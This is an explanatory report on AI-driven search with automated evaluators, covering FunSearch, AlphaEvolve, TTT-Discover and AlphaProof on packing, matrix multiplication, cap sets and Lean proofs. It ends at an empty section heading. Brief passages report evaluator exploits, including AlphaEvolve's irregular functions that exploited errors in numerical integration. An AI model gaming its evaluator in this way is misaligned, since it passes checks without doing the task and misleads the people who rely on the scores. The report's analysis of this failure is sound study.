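# Large-Scale Search with Automated Evaluators: Where Computing Power Buys Superhuman Results

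## What is an automated evaluator, and why does it matter for search?

An automated evaluator is a computer program that takes a proposed answer to a problem and returns a score or a verdict without human judgement. If the evaluator takes little computing power to run, a computer can propose thousands or millions of answers, score them all and keep the best. Engineers have worked this way for decades. In the 2020s, large language models began to generate the proposals, and systems such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have combined these models with automated evaluators to beat long-standing records in several branches of mathematics.

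A generator proposes a candidate answer, such as a program, proof, circuit or molecule, and the evaluator scores it. A selection rule then determines which candidates to keep and what to give the generator next. This loop repeats until the search budget, which is all the computing used for generating and evaluating, runs out. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the goal as p* = arg max V(p), where p ranges over the possible programs and V is the evaluator. When searching for a proof of a theorem T, any proof π with Verifier(π, T) = 1 is sufficient, so candidates don't need to be ranked.

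The simplest selection rule is independent sampling, which draws many candidates from the problem statement alone and keeps the best. Evolutionary search uses earlier results to produce new candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the process: a language model alters some of the better-scoring programs, the evaluator runs and scores the altered versions, and the best of those become the parents of the next round. People still supply the evaluator, which is usually very simple for mathematical problems, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). To find the largest graph with some property, for example, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property and returns the graph's size. Most candidates can be worthless without harming the result, because a bad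 one uses some computing power and is then discarded.

### Checking a packing of 26 circles

One small problem shows how little an evaluator may need to contain. The task is to place 26 circles, of any sizes, inside a square of side 1 so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate is a list of 78 numbers: for each circle i, the coordinates xᵢ and yᵢ of its centre and its radius rᵢ. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, write out the conditions. Circle i lies inside the square if

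rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ,

which makes four comparisons per circle and 104 in all. Circles i and j do not overlap if

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

Twenty-six circles form 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs, so this adds 325 comparisons. If all 429 comparisons hold and no radius is negative, the score is the sum of the radii. Otherwise, the packing is invalid.

This check does not depend on where the 78 numbers came from. The best packing on record before 2025 had a sum of 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a later system that passed that score within 150 program evaluations, and Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, reached 2.63598308 with a small open model. In August 2026, the record listed in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* was 2.635983084918, the same figure to eight decimals. Other entries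 in that table include packings that David Cantrell posted to an internet forum around 2011, results from commercial optimisation software and results from language-model systems, all ranked by the same rule.

When competing results differ only in the sixth decimal place, the evaluator's tolerance for error matters. OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, lets circles overlap by up to one millionth, while AlphaEvolve's own evaluator allows no overlap. Wang, Su and colleagues therefore treat the two versions as separate problems, and shrank their radii slightly to pass the strict one. Berthold and colleagues observe that optimisation software tends to use up whatever tolerance it is given to improve the score. They required every condition to hold with zero tolerance in double precision, the usual 16-digit arithmetic of computers, and added that even this does not prove a solution is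 valid in exact arithmetic.

The check also doesn't show whether a better packing exists, so the evaluator can rank any two packings but cannot signal when a search should stop. Area gives a rough upper bound. The circles cannot cover more than the whole unit square, so the squares of their radii sum to at most 1/π. Since the mean of the radii cannot exceed their root mean square, the sum of n radii is at most √(n/π). For 26 circles that is about 2.877, some nine per cent above the record. Berthold and colleagues report that proofs of optimality exist only for some trivial cases.

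### Why checking is often easier than finding

Checking an arrangement, given its 78 numbers, takes a few hundred comparisons, and the work grows only with the square of the number of circles. Searching for the best arrangement is much harder, because the search covers a space of 78 dimensions, full of arrangements that are not the best but that no small adjustment improves. Optimisation problems with conditions of this type are in general "NP-hard", which roughly means that no known method solves every case without the time exploding as the problem grows.

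Factoring is an extreme case of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the primes back, a computer can confirm a correct answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*). Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, call this the generator-verifier gap and built a test of 113 mostly unsolved problems around it. A short program can check an answer to any of them, and most leading models score under 10 per cent.

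Some tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, while finding out whether it helps people would take years. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. Reading someone else's code for errors is slow, but once somebody has written thorough tests, checking the next thousand programs is quick.

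Wei draws a "verifier's law" from such cases: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The five properties that Wei says make a task verifiable are agreement on what a good answer is, speed, the ability to check many answers at once, low noise, and a continuous score that ranks answers by quality. The continuous score deserves more weight than its place at the end of the list suggests. Factoring has the other four properties but is still hard to solve by search, because a wrong guess gives no hint of how wrong it is, whereas a packing that scores 2.60 is a step towards one that scores 2.63. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve does well when it has a smooth score to climb and sometimes struggles otherwise. So the law's prediction that AI will solve everything solvable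 and easy to verify looks too strong, unless "solvable" excludes problems like factoring.

### Four kinds of evaluator

The circle check is an exact evaluator because it directly measures what the problem asks for. A proxy evaluator estimates what people want, so it can be wrong about a candidate even when its own code has no bugs. Four kinds of evaluator are used in practice, and they fail in different ways.

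An **exact check** tests a candidate against a complete definition, as with packings or with proofs in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. It can still fail if the code or the definition is wrong. Wang, Su and colleagues found that the published evaluator for one of AlphaEvolve's problems, on a mathematical inequality, contained typos, so it scored a slightly different problem from the intended one. Rounding errors can also make the check inexact. To prevent this in their search for faster matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded every entry of a candidate to a whole or half number before testing it.

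A **measurement** evaluates a design by running it and recording what happens. For example, an engineer who wants faster code times each version. Each timing reflects real performance, but only on one machine, with one set of inputs, at one moment. Repeating the measurement averages out random variation but doesn't correct for test inputs that differ from those the code will receive in use.

A **simulation** computes how a design would behave. For example, chemists use approximate quantum mechanics to estimate the energy of a crystal before anyone makes it. Simulation errors are systematic because they come from what the model leaves out or simplifies, so running the simulation again repeats them.

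A **trained model's judgement** is the loosest of the four. Either a neural network trained on past examples predicts a property, or a language model grades an answer against written criteria. Novikov and colleagues offer language-model grading as an option for qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity. A trained model is least reliable on candidates unlike those it learned from, which a search for new things tends to produce.

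Many evaluators mix these kinds. For problems that ask for an exact formula, Wang, Motwani and colleagues compare the value of a proposed formula with a reference number to as many as 20 digits. This comparison is quick and deterministic, but a match does not prove that the formula is right. They call matching answers high-confidence conjectures. Before the comparison, a language model screens each answer for forbidden tricks such as hard-coded constants. If the model misses one, the comparison will accept an approximation disguised as an exact formula.

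Search also magnifies error, because it selects the candidates with the highest scores, and those scores are more likely to be too high. Suppose that 1,000 candidates are equally good and that the evaluator adds an independent, normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ to each true value. The top score will overstate the true value by about 3.2σ on average. With a million candidates, the overstatement grows to about 4.9σ. An evaluator accurate enough to rate ten designs may therefore be too inaccurate to choose among ten million. Evaluator exploits are a worse problem. These are candidates that score well because of an error or gap in the evaluator, without doing the task.

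### Language models and inference-time computing

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text and code to predict the next fragment of a document. It writes by drawing one fragment after another at random from its predictions, so the same request yields different answers each time. This makes it a good source of variations. A random edit to a program usually breaks it, whereas a model's edit is usually working code with some idea behind it. The request can also include human advice. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reproduces a request for the 26-circle task that includes AlphaEvolve's score of 2.635 and hints that dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns and that perfect symmetry may not be optimal.

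Training a model takes one large block of computing, and each later use takes some as well. The computing done during use is called inference-time computing. A user can apply more of it to a single problem by letting the model reason for longer, drawing more answers or running more evaluations. The evaluations can take up most of this computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. In some systems, training can continue during use. ThetaEvolve, for example, can keep training its model during the search, with the evaluator's scores as the reward.

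Extra computing power can increase width, the number of separate runs, or depth, the number of successive improvement steps within each run. Width is easy to increase, since separate runs can go on separate machines. Within a run, each step needs the score from the step before, so slow evaluations limit how many steps fit into a week. When Georgiev and colleagues raised the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20 on one problem, with the threads sharing their best constructions, the search passed the published record much sooner but used more language-model calls in total to get there.

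### Go and AlphaZero

The best-known precedent is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won a finished game, but a mid-game position has no such score and far too many possible continuations to play out. DeepMind therefore trained one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate the winner from any position, and AlphaGo used both to guide its search through likely continuations. The second network was a proxy evaluator trained on the results of an exact one.

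AlphaGo had begun by learning from human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules. It played millions of games against itself, and after each batch it adjusted its network to better predict the moves its search preferred and the results of the games. Using the same method for each game, it surpassed the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Because the rules allowed every game to be scored automatically, DeepMind could produce more training data by using more computing power.

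A search for a packing or an algorithm needs to succeed only once, on one problem, whereas a game player has to handle any position an opponent creates. Wei points out that such a search therefore avoids the usual worry in machine learning, that a system has fitted itself too closely to its test, because the test is the problem people want solved.

### What "superhuman" means

In this report, a superhuman result is one that beats the best known human result on the same measure, regardless of the size of the gain or the general ability of the system. For example, AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles scored 2.63586, less than 0.1 per cent above the best known human result of 2.634.

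A new record is also stronger evidence when many specialists have already attacked the problem with good tools than when few have revisited it. The old record listing gave only three decimals, and according to Packomania, its own program improved many of Cantrell's packings soon after they appeared, on a web page that vanished in 2012. For 32 circles, AlphaEvolve beat the listed record with 2.93794, and Berthold and colleagues then reached 2.93957 by entering the conditions into standard optimisation software. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements.

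Automated search can save expert labour without producing a superhuman result. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up each of 67 mathematical problems, and in most of them AlphaEvolve only rediscovered the best known answer. A machine can also be slower than people. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, which is in the silver-medal range. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, they took far longer than the contestants' time limit. The result was not superhuman, but few people had expected a machine to achieve it.

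## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find new results?

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch in 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Both run an evolutionary search over programs, and neither trains its language model during the search. They store their progress only in a database of scored programs, which they draw on for each new prompt to the model.

### One iteration of AlphaEvolve

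AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which also makes a good example of the loop. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice over handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Every method of this type amounts to writing a fixed 16 × 16 × 16 array of zeros and ones, T, as a sum of R simple terms:

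T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

Each u, v and w is a list of 16 numbers, and the term u⊗v⊗w has the entry u(i)·v(j)·w(k) at position (i, j, k). Each term requires one multiplication, so the aim is to find a sum with fewer terms.

The candidate in this search is a program that looks for the numbers. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard one, which fills the lists with random values and then adjusts them in small steps to reduce the difference between the sum and T. They marked the parts of the code that the model could change. Each iteration then runs as follows:

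1. The database supplies one program to alter, called the parent, and several others as inspiration.
2. The software assembles these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions on how to propose a change. Users can add equations, research papers or advice. A language model can also write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database of their own.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each of which gives a block of existing code and the text to put in its place. The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones.
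4. The software applies the edits to the parent, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child on a small test that catches broken code, then on tests of rising difficulty. A child that does badly at one stage never reaches the next, which saves computing.
6. The database stores the child with its scores and output, and may later offer it as a parent or an inspiration.

For matrix multiplication, the evaluator runs each child program with several random seeds. It records the lowest number of terms the child reaches and the share of seeds that reach it. The lowest number of terms is a whole number that seldom changes, so the share is needed to detect smaller improvements. A child that reaches 49 terms more reliably than its parent gets a better score, even if neither has reached 48.

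Novikov and colleagues count 15 successive mutations in the line of programs that led to their matrix results. For example, the model added random noise to the adjustment steps and a penalty that pulls the entries towards whole and half numbers. Noise and penalties are familiar tools in machine learning, and the gain came from finding a combination that suits this problem. Georgiev and colleagues give a similar account of AlphaEvolve's successes in mathematics. They say it finds constructions that people could have found by combining standard ideas, but that nobody had spent the time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

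The choice of parent in the first step largely determines whether the search gets stuck. If the software always chose the best program, the database would soon fill with near copies of it. FunSearch therefore divides its programs into "islands" that evolve separately. It periodically clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from an older algorithm, MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of many kinds. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improves results on the one they care about, perhaps because it keeps a wider range of programs in the prompts.

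### Why search for a program and not for the object itself?

FunSearch's main success was on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Geometrically, each list is a point, and no three points in a cap set lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible lists, and Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, put the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, so no computer can try every collection.

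To find large cap sets with FunSearch, researchers wrote a short program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it completes a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that returned zero for every list. The evaluator returned the size of the resulting set. FunSearch matched the best known sizes for dimensions 3 to 7, and in dimension 8 it found a cap set of 512 lists, where the previous record was 496.

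Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that the problems people care about usually have structured solutions, which a short program can describe. A few lines of code generate all 237,984 vectors in one of their later constructions. A small edit to such code changes thousands of vectors in a coordinated way, which a search that alters vectors one at a time could hardly do. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a search among short programs would also rarely run into objects that look good locally but are not the best, because many of them may have no short description.

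People can also learn from a program more easily than from a long list of numbers. On a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that a priority function handled twelve coordinates in four groups of three. The set it built stayed the same when they rotated the three coordinates within any one group. They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made it feasible to search in much larger dimensions. The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is called the "capacity". The first program raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

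The argument from short descriptions fails for irregular objects. Speed is also a problem, because a conventional search can score a great many simple candidates in the time a language model takes to write one program. Georgiev and colleagues address both problems with what they call search mode. Each program is itself a search method, which receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to the model can therefore start a fast search through millions of objects. Early in a run, the programs that do best make broad changes, and later ones make fine adjustments. The final object often comes from several programs run in sequence, none of which would have found it alone.

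This mode proved valuable on an inequality about autocorrelation, which measures how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The task is to find a step function that makes a certain ratio as large as possible, and the ratio cannot exceed 1. The best published value had been 0.8892. A quick AlphaEvolve experiment reached 0.8962, and then the mathematicians Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues resumed their AlphaEvolve run, which also found gradient-based methods and reached 0.961 after several more hours. The resulting function has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that they found it hard to plot.

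Search mode gives an answer for one size of problem and says little about the next. In generalizer mode, the program must build a solution for any n, and its score is an average over many values of n. This is harder, but it can turn up a formula that mathematicians can prove. One example concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid of p³ points where p is a prime and the grid wraps around at its edges. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets of size

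p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8,

which for p = 5 is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms were already known, so the improvement lies in the smaller remainder. DeepMind's Deep Think, a language-model system for long reasoning, wrote a proof of the formula, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. For four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to check the proofs by hand. Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalise better if the prompt shows earlier solutions only for small n.

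### From a million samples to thousands

AlphaEvolve makes fewer, larger and better-informed edits than FunSearch. The table compares typical use of the two systems (Novikov et al.; Romera-Paredes et al.).

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Evaluating one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours on many machines; about 100 compute-hours is feasible |
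| Model samples | About a million | Thousands |
| Language model | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro; better models give better results |
| Prompt | Two earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, outputs and background material |
| Measures optimised | One | One or several |

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, calls the drop in the number of samples remarkable and unexpected, and wants a better explanation of it. Novikov and colleagues offer a partial one. Their results on matrix multiplication got worse when they removed the background material from the prompt, used only a small model, let the model change only one function, or turned off evolution so that every prompt started from the same initial program.

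However, using fewer samples does not always reduce the total computing needed. At the limits in the table, evaluating a million FunSearch candidates would take about 333,000 processor-hours, and evaluating 5,000 AlphaEvolve candidates would take 500,000 compute-hours. Most problems stay far below these limits. At 1,000 seconds per candidate, which Novikov and colleagues give as an example budget for mathematics, 5,000 candidates would take about 1,400 hours. Using fewer samples matters most when each evaluation is slow, because running a million slow evaluations would be impractical.

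### Matrix multiplication and the first 50 problems

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method, which uses 49. However, methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Unlike Strassen's, they do not work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, so they are less useful for multiplying large matrices. An earlier AI system had also found a 47-multiplication method for arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve improved 13 other records for matrices of various shapes, such as 63 multiplications instead of 66 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 one. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, it only matched the record.

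Davis doubts that the 48-multiplication method has practical value. It involves complex numbers even if the matrices contain only real ones, and a complex multiplication takes three real multiplications. The number of real multiplications needed for real matrices therefore lies between 50 and 144. Applying the method repeatedly to blocks still reduces the exponent in the running time from about 2.807 to 2.792. But if every multiplication is complex, it would need fewer real multiplications than Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about 10³² rows. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic largely removed this objection by publishing a 48-multiplication method that needs no complex numbers.

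Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent, starting each time from a simple or random construction. One improvement concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The proven upper limit is 868.

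In the kissing-number search, the evaluator adds up the overlaps between spheres, so a valid arrangement scores zero. Rounding errors often prevent the computer from reaching exactly zero, but Georgiev and colleagues found that a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for a simple mathematical argument to prove that a valid arrangement exists.

Davis, who claims no expertise in these problems, finds it hard to say how much such gains matter. Two other teams had each reached 592 spheres shortly before, one by studying geometric symmetries and one by extending a standard optimisation method, and Davis suspects that their approaches will prove more fruitful. That suspicion is reasonable for a single record, but a structure found by search can also serve as a component of a general theorem. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find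 finite structures that strengthen results on how hard it is even to approximate the best solution of certain optimisation problems. One is a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

### What happened on all 67 problems

The larger study by Georgiev and colleagues shows more fairly how often the method works, because it reports every problem they tried, including some they attempted only briefly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. By that standard, the achievement is mostly in covering so many areas with only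 a few hours' preparation for each.

Several results depended on what people put in the prompt. One problem asks for small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points. A set is a Nikodym set if every point x in the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out roughly q^(3/2) points. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer for large q. The mathematicians running it then added to the prompt that sets of the better size exist, without describing any. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and later matched the known result.

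On another problem, AlphaEvolve needed the mathematicians to supply a method. A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers such that every whole number from 1 to n is the difference of two of them. Its score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers for n = 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it until the mathematicians provided code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets. It then reached 2.6390, one of the larger gains in the study.

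The team first asked the model to propose mathematical functions directly, but it kept producing irregular ones that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. They later developed search mode, and they think restricting the model to simple step functions would have avoided the problem. Over the whole project, they found that subject experts always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did.

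### How much of the work was human tuning?

The most important complaint in Davis's critique, published in June 2025 before the 67-problem study, is about missing information. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and finding good ones can take experience and repeated attempts. Novikov and colleagues did not report how much human time each result took, how many configurations they tried or how much computing they used. They also left out the statements of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made no improvement. Readers therefore could not tell whether a record came from one ordinary run or from the best of many carefully adjusted ones.

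The 67-problem study answers the complaint about unlisted problems. For example, Davis had asked whether the team tried kissing numbers only in dimension 11, and the study's table covers dimensions 1 to 11. On one autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound by spending a few US dollars on calls to a cheap model, spread over many runs. They repeated that experiment dozens of times with different settings and reported the averages, so the success did not depend on one lucky run. The same model failed to find the most elaborate Nikodym sets.

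The study partly confirms Davis's suspicion about tuning. Georgiev and colleagues say they got better at writing prompts as they worked, and they give no full count of the runs and prompts used for each record. Some of what they learned is hard to pass on. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though the team does not know why. AlphaEvolve's results therefore show what the software and skilled mathematicians achieve together, and nobody yet knows how well it would do with its default settings and an inexperienced user.

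Outsiders can test this better on systems they can run themselves. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) report results for every problem they attempted, using an open model, public code and mostly the same settings. A run costs about $500, and they say they never intervened in the optimisation on the autocorrelation problems. Their results show that a loop of this general kind can set mathematical records without much tuning for each problem, though they don't show how AlphaEvolve itself would perform without expert help.

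### Training the model during the search

TTT-Discover, built by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, differs from AlphaEvolve mainly in that it keeps training the model during the search, as ThetaEvolve does. At each of 50 steps, the software generates 512 candidates, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely, for a total of 25,600 candidates. The adjusted model is used only for the problem it was trained on.

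Ordinary reinforcement learning would train the model to raise its average score, but a record needs only one excellent candidate. TTT-Discover therefore maximises, for each starting solution,

log E[exp(β·R)],

where R is the score of a candidate, E is the average over the model's answers and β controls how much the best answers count. Suppose that one way of writing programs always scores 0.6, while a riskier way scores 0.5 nine times in ten and 1.0 otherwise. The safe way has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.55. With β = 10, however, the formula gives it 6.0 and the risky way about 7.8, so training favours the risky one. The software adjusts β as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one leaves too little to learn from later.

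TTT-Discover also has its own rule for choosing which earlier solution s to build on. It picks those with the highest value of

Q(s) + c·P(s)·√(1 + T)/(1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best score reached by any candidate built directly on s, P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher, n(s) counts how often the search has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such attempts and c is a constant. The second term shrinks each time the search returns to s, so the search also tries promising solutions that it has neglected. The rule adapts one that AlphaZero used to choose moves.

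In 1955, Paul Erdős posed a problem about how much two halves of a set of numbers must overlap when one is shifted. TTT-Discover lowered the upper bound to 0.380876, compared with 0.380924 for AlphaEvolve and 0.380927 for the human record. TTT-Discover also set a record on one autocorrelation inequality, fell just short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961 on another, and tied on packing circles. Training explains only part of the gain on the Erdős problem, since drawing 25,600 independent samples from the same model without that training gave 0.380906, which also beats AlphaEvolve.

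SimpleTES, also from 2026, doesn't change the model's weights and focuses on choosing what goes into each prompt. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes it as a set of parallel lines of improvement, all using one open model. Its selection rule resembles TTT-Discover's. A solution gets credit for the success of later solutions it inspired, and a bonus if few prompts have included it. A mediocre program that led to several strong ones can therefore be chosen for a prompt ahead of a better program that led to none. SimpleTES carries nothing over from one run to the next.

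Keeping lessons in an external memory may be a more efficient way to learn from a search than training the model's weights. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Song, Wang and Bu (2026) replaced the training with a memory of lessons from earlier attempts, which the software keeps revising and uses to guide later ones, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The memory did better on all five mathematical tasks they tried, with 83 to 85 per cent less computing and roughly half the running time.

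## How do AlphaProof and later systems search for formal proofs?

A proof is either complete and correct or it is not, so a search for one has no smooth score to improve, unlike AlphaEvolve's searches, and needs other guidance. AlphaProof and most of its successors get some of that guidance from the proof assistant Lean, software that checks proofs and responds to every step.

### A short proof in Lean

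Suppose that n, m and k are natural numbers and that n ≤ m. Then n + k ≤ m + k. In Lean, the statement and a proof of it look like this:

```
theorem add_same (m n k : ℕ) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih => exact Nat.succ_le_succ ih
```

The first line is the specification. It introduces three natural numbers, gives the name h to the assumption that n ≤ m, and states the goal after the last single colon. The lines below it are tactics, which are commands that change the goal. Before the first tactic, Lean displays this state, in which the symbol ⊢ marks what remains to be proved:

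```
h : n ≤ m
⊢ n + k ≤ m + k
```

The tactic `induction k` replaces this goal with two new ones. The first is the case k = 0, with the goal n + 0 ≤ m + 0. The second is the step from k to k + 1, where the goal is n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1) and Lean adds the assumption ih, that n + k ≤ m + k. Since adding zero changes nothing, `exact h` closes the first goal. The last line closes the second with a fact from Lean's library, that adding 1 to both sides preserves an inequality. No goals are left, so the proof is complete.

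After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or shows the new goals. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that tactics are programs and may contain bugs, so acceptance depends on the kernel, a small core program that checks the finished proof. A search program gets the same responses as a human user, so it can discard an illegal step at once and determine with certainty when it has finished.

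Lean's check does not show whether a legal step helped. For example, the tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with the goal of deriving a contradiction from the assumptions. Lean would accept it in the proof above, but the assumption n ≤ m leads to no contradiction, so the search could keep taking legal steps forever without finishing the proof. A prover therefore needs to estimate which unfinished proofs are worth continuing, as AlphaGo did for unfinished games.

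### How AlphaProof learned to choose tactics

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method. AlphaZero could generate unlimited training games, but people have written few proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the developers therefore trained a Gemini model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. The announcement describes about a million informal problems, while Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports 80 million translated statements, possibly because the model produced many versions of each problem.

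Many translations could be wrong without harming the training, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a problem to solve. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an account of a talk by Thomas Hubert, who helped lead the project, says DeepMind just needed a lot of problems stated in Lean. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could learn even from a translation that turned a true statement into a false one.

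A second language model proposes the steps of a proof. It learned common steps from Lean's main library, then trained on each of its own proofs that Lean verified, which helped it with harder problems. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad.

For each problem, AlphaProof builds a tree in which every node is an unfinished proof and every branch is a tactic. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by the DeepMind researcher Julian Schrittwieser, describes one difference from the search used in Go. A move in Go leads to a single position, but a tactic such as induction can leave several goals, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof groups these goals in a special node and passes back the value of the hardest one. Averaging the values would make a tactic that left one trivial goal and one hopeless goal look fairly promising.

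AlphaProof searches entirely in Lean's language rather than translating a proof first written in English, as Wieser (2024) confirmed to other Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Its proofs look very unlike human work. In the same discussion, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noted that one proof begins by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, and then makes the whole substantive argument in the first case. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so its check does not discourage pointless steps.

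### Training on variants of one hard problem

AlphaProof cannot learn directly from a problem it cannot yet solve, because every attempt fails. TTT-Discover, described in the previous section, can train on its target problem because some candidates score better than others long before any sets a record. AlphaProof instead uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it generates variations of the hard problem, tries to prove them, and learns from its successes until it can solve the original. According to the account of Hubert's talk, the changes to the model apply only to the problem at hand, and Hubert suggested that this step was crucial.

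Rute (2024) reports some examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in a podcast, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. The first problem of the 2024 Olympiad shows why such variants might help. It asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. If α is a whole number, the rounding disappears and the sum is α·n(n + 1)/2. For n = 2 this is 3α, which is even only if α is even, and every even α works for all n. This easy variant already produces the full answer, the even integers. What remains is to rule out the numbers that are not whole.

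Because the variants come from the problem itself, this method needs no library of similar problems. However, it needs a lot of computing for each problem, which probably helps explain why AlphaProof's solutions took so long.

### The 2024 Olympiad result

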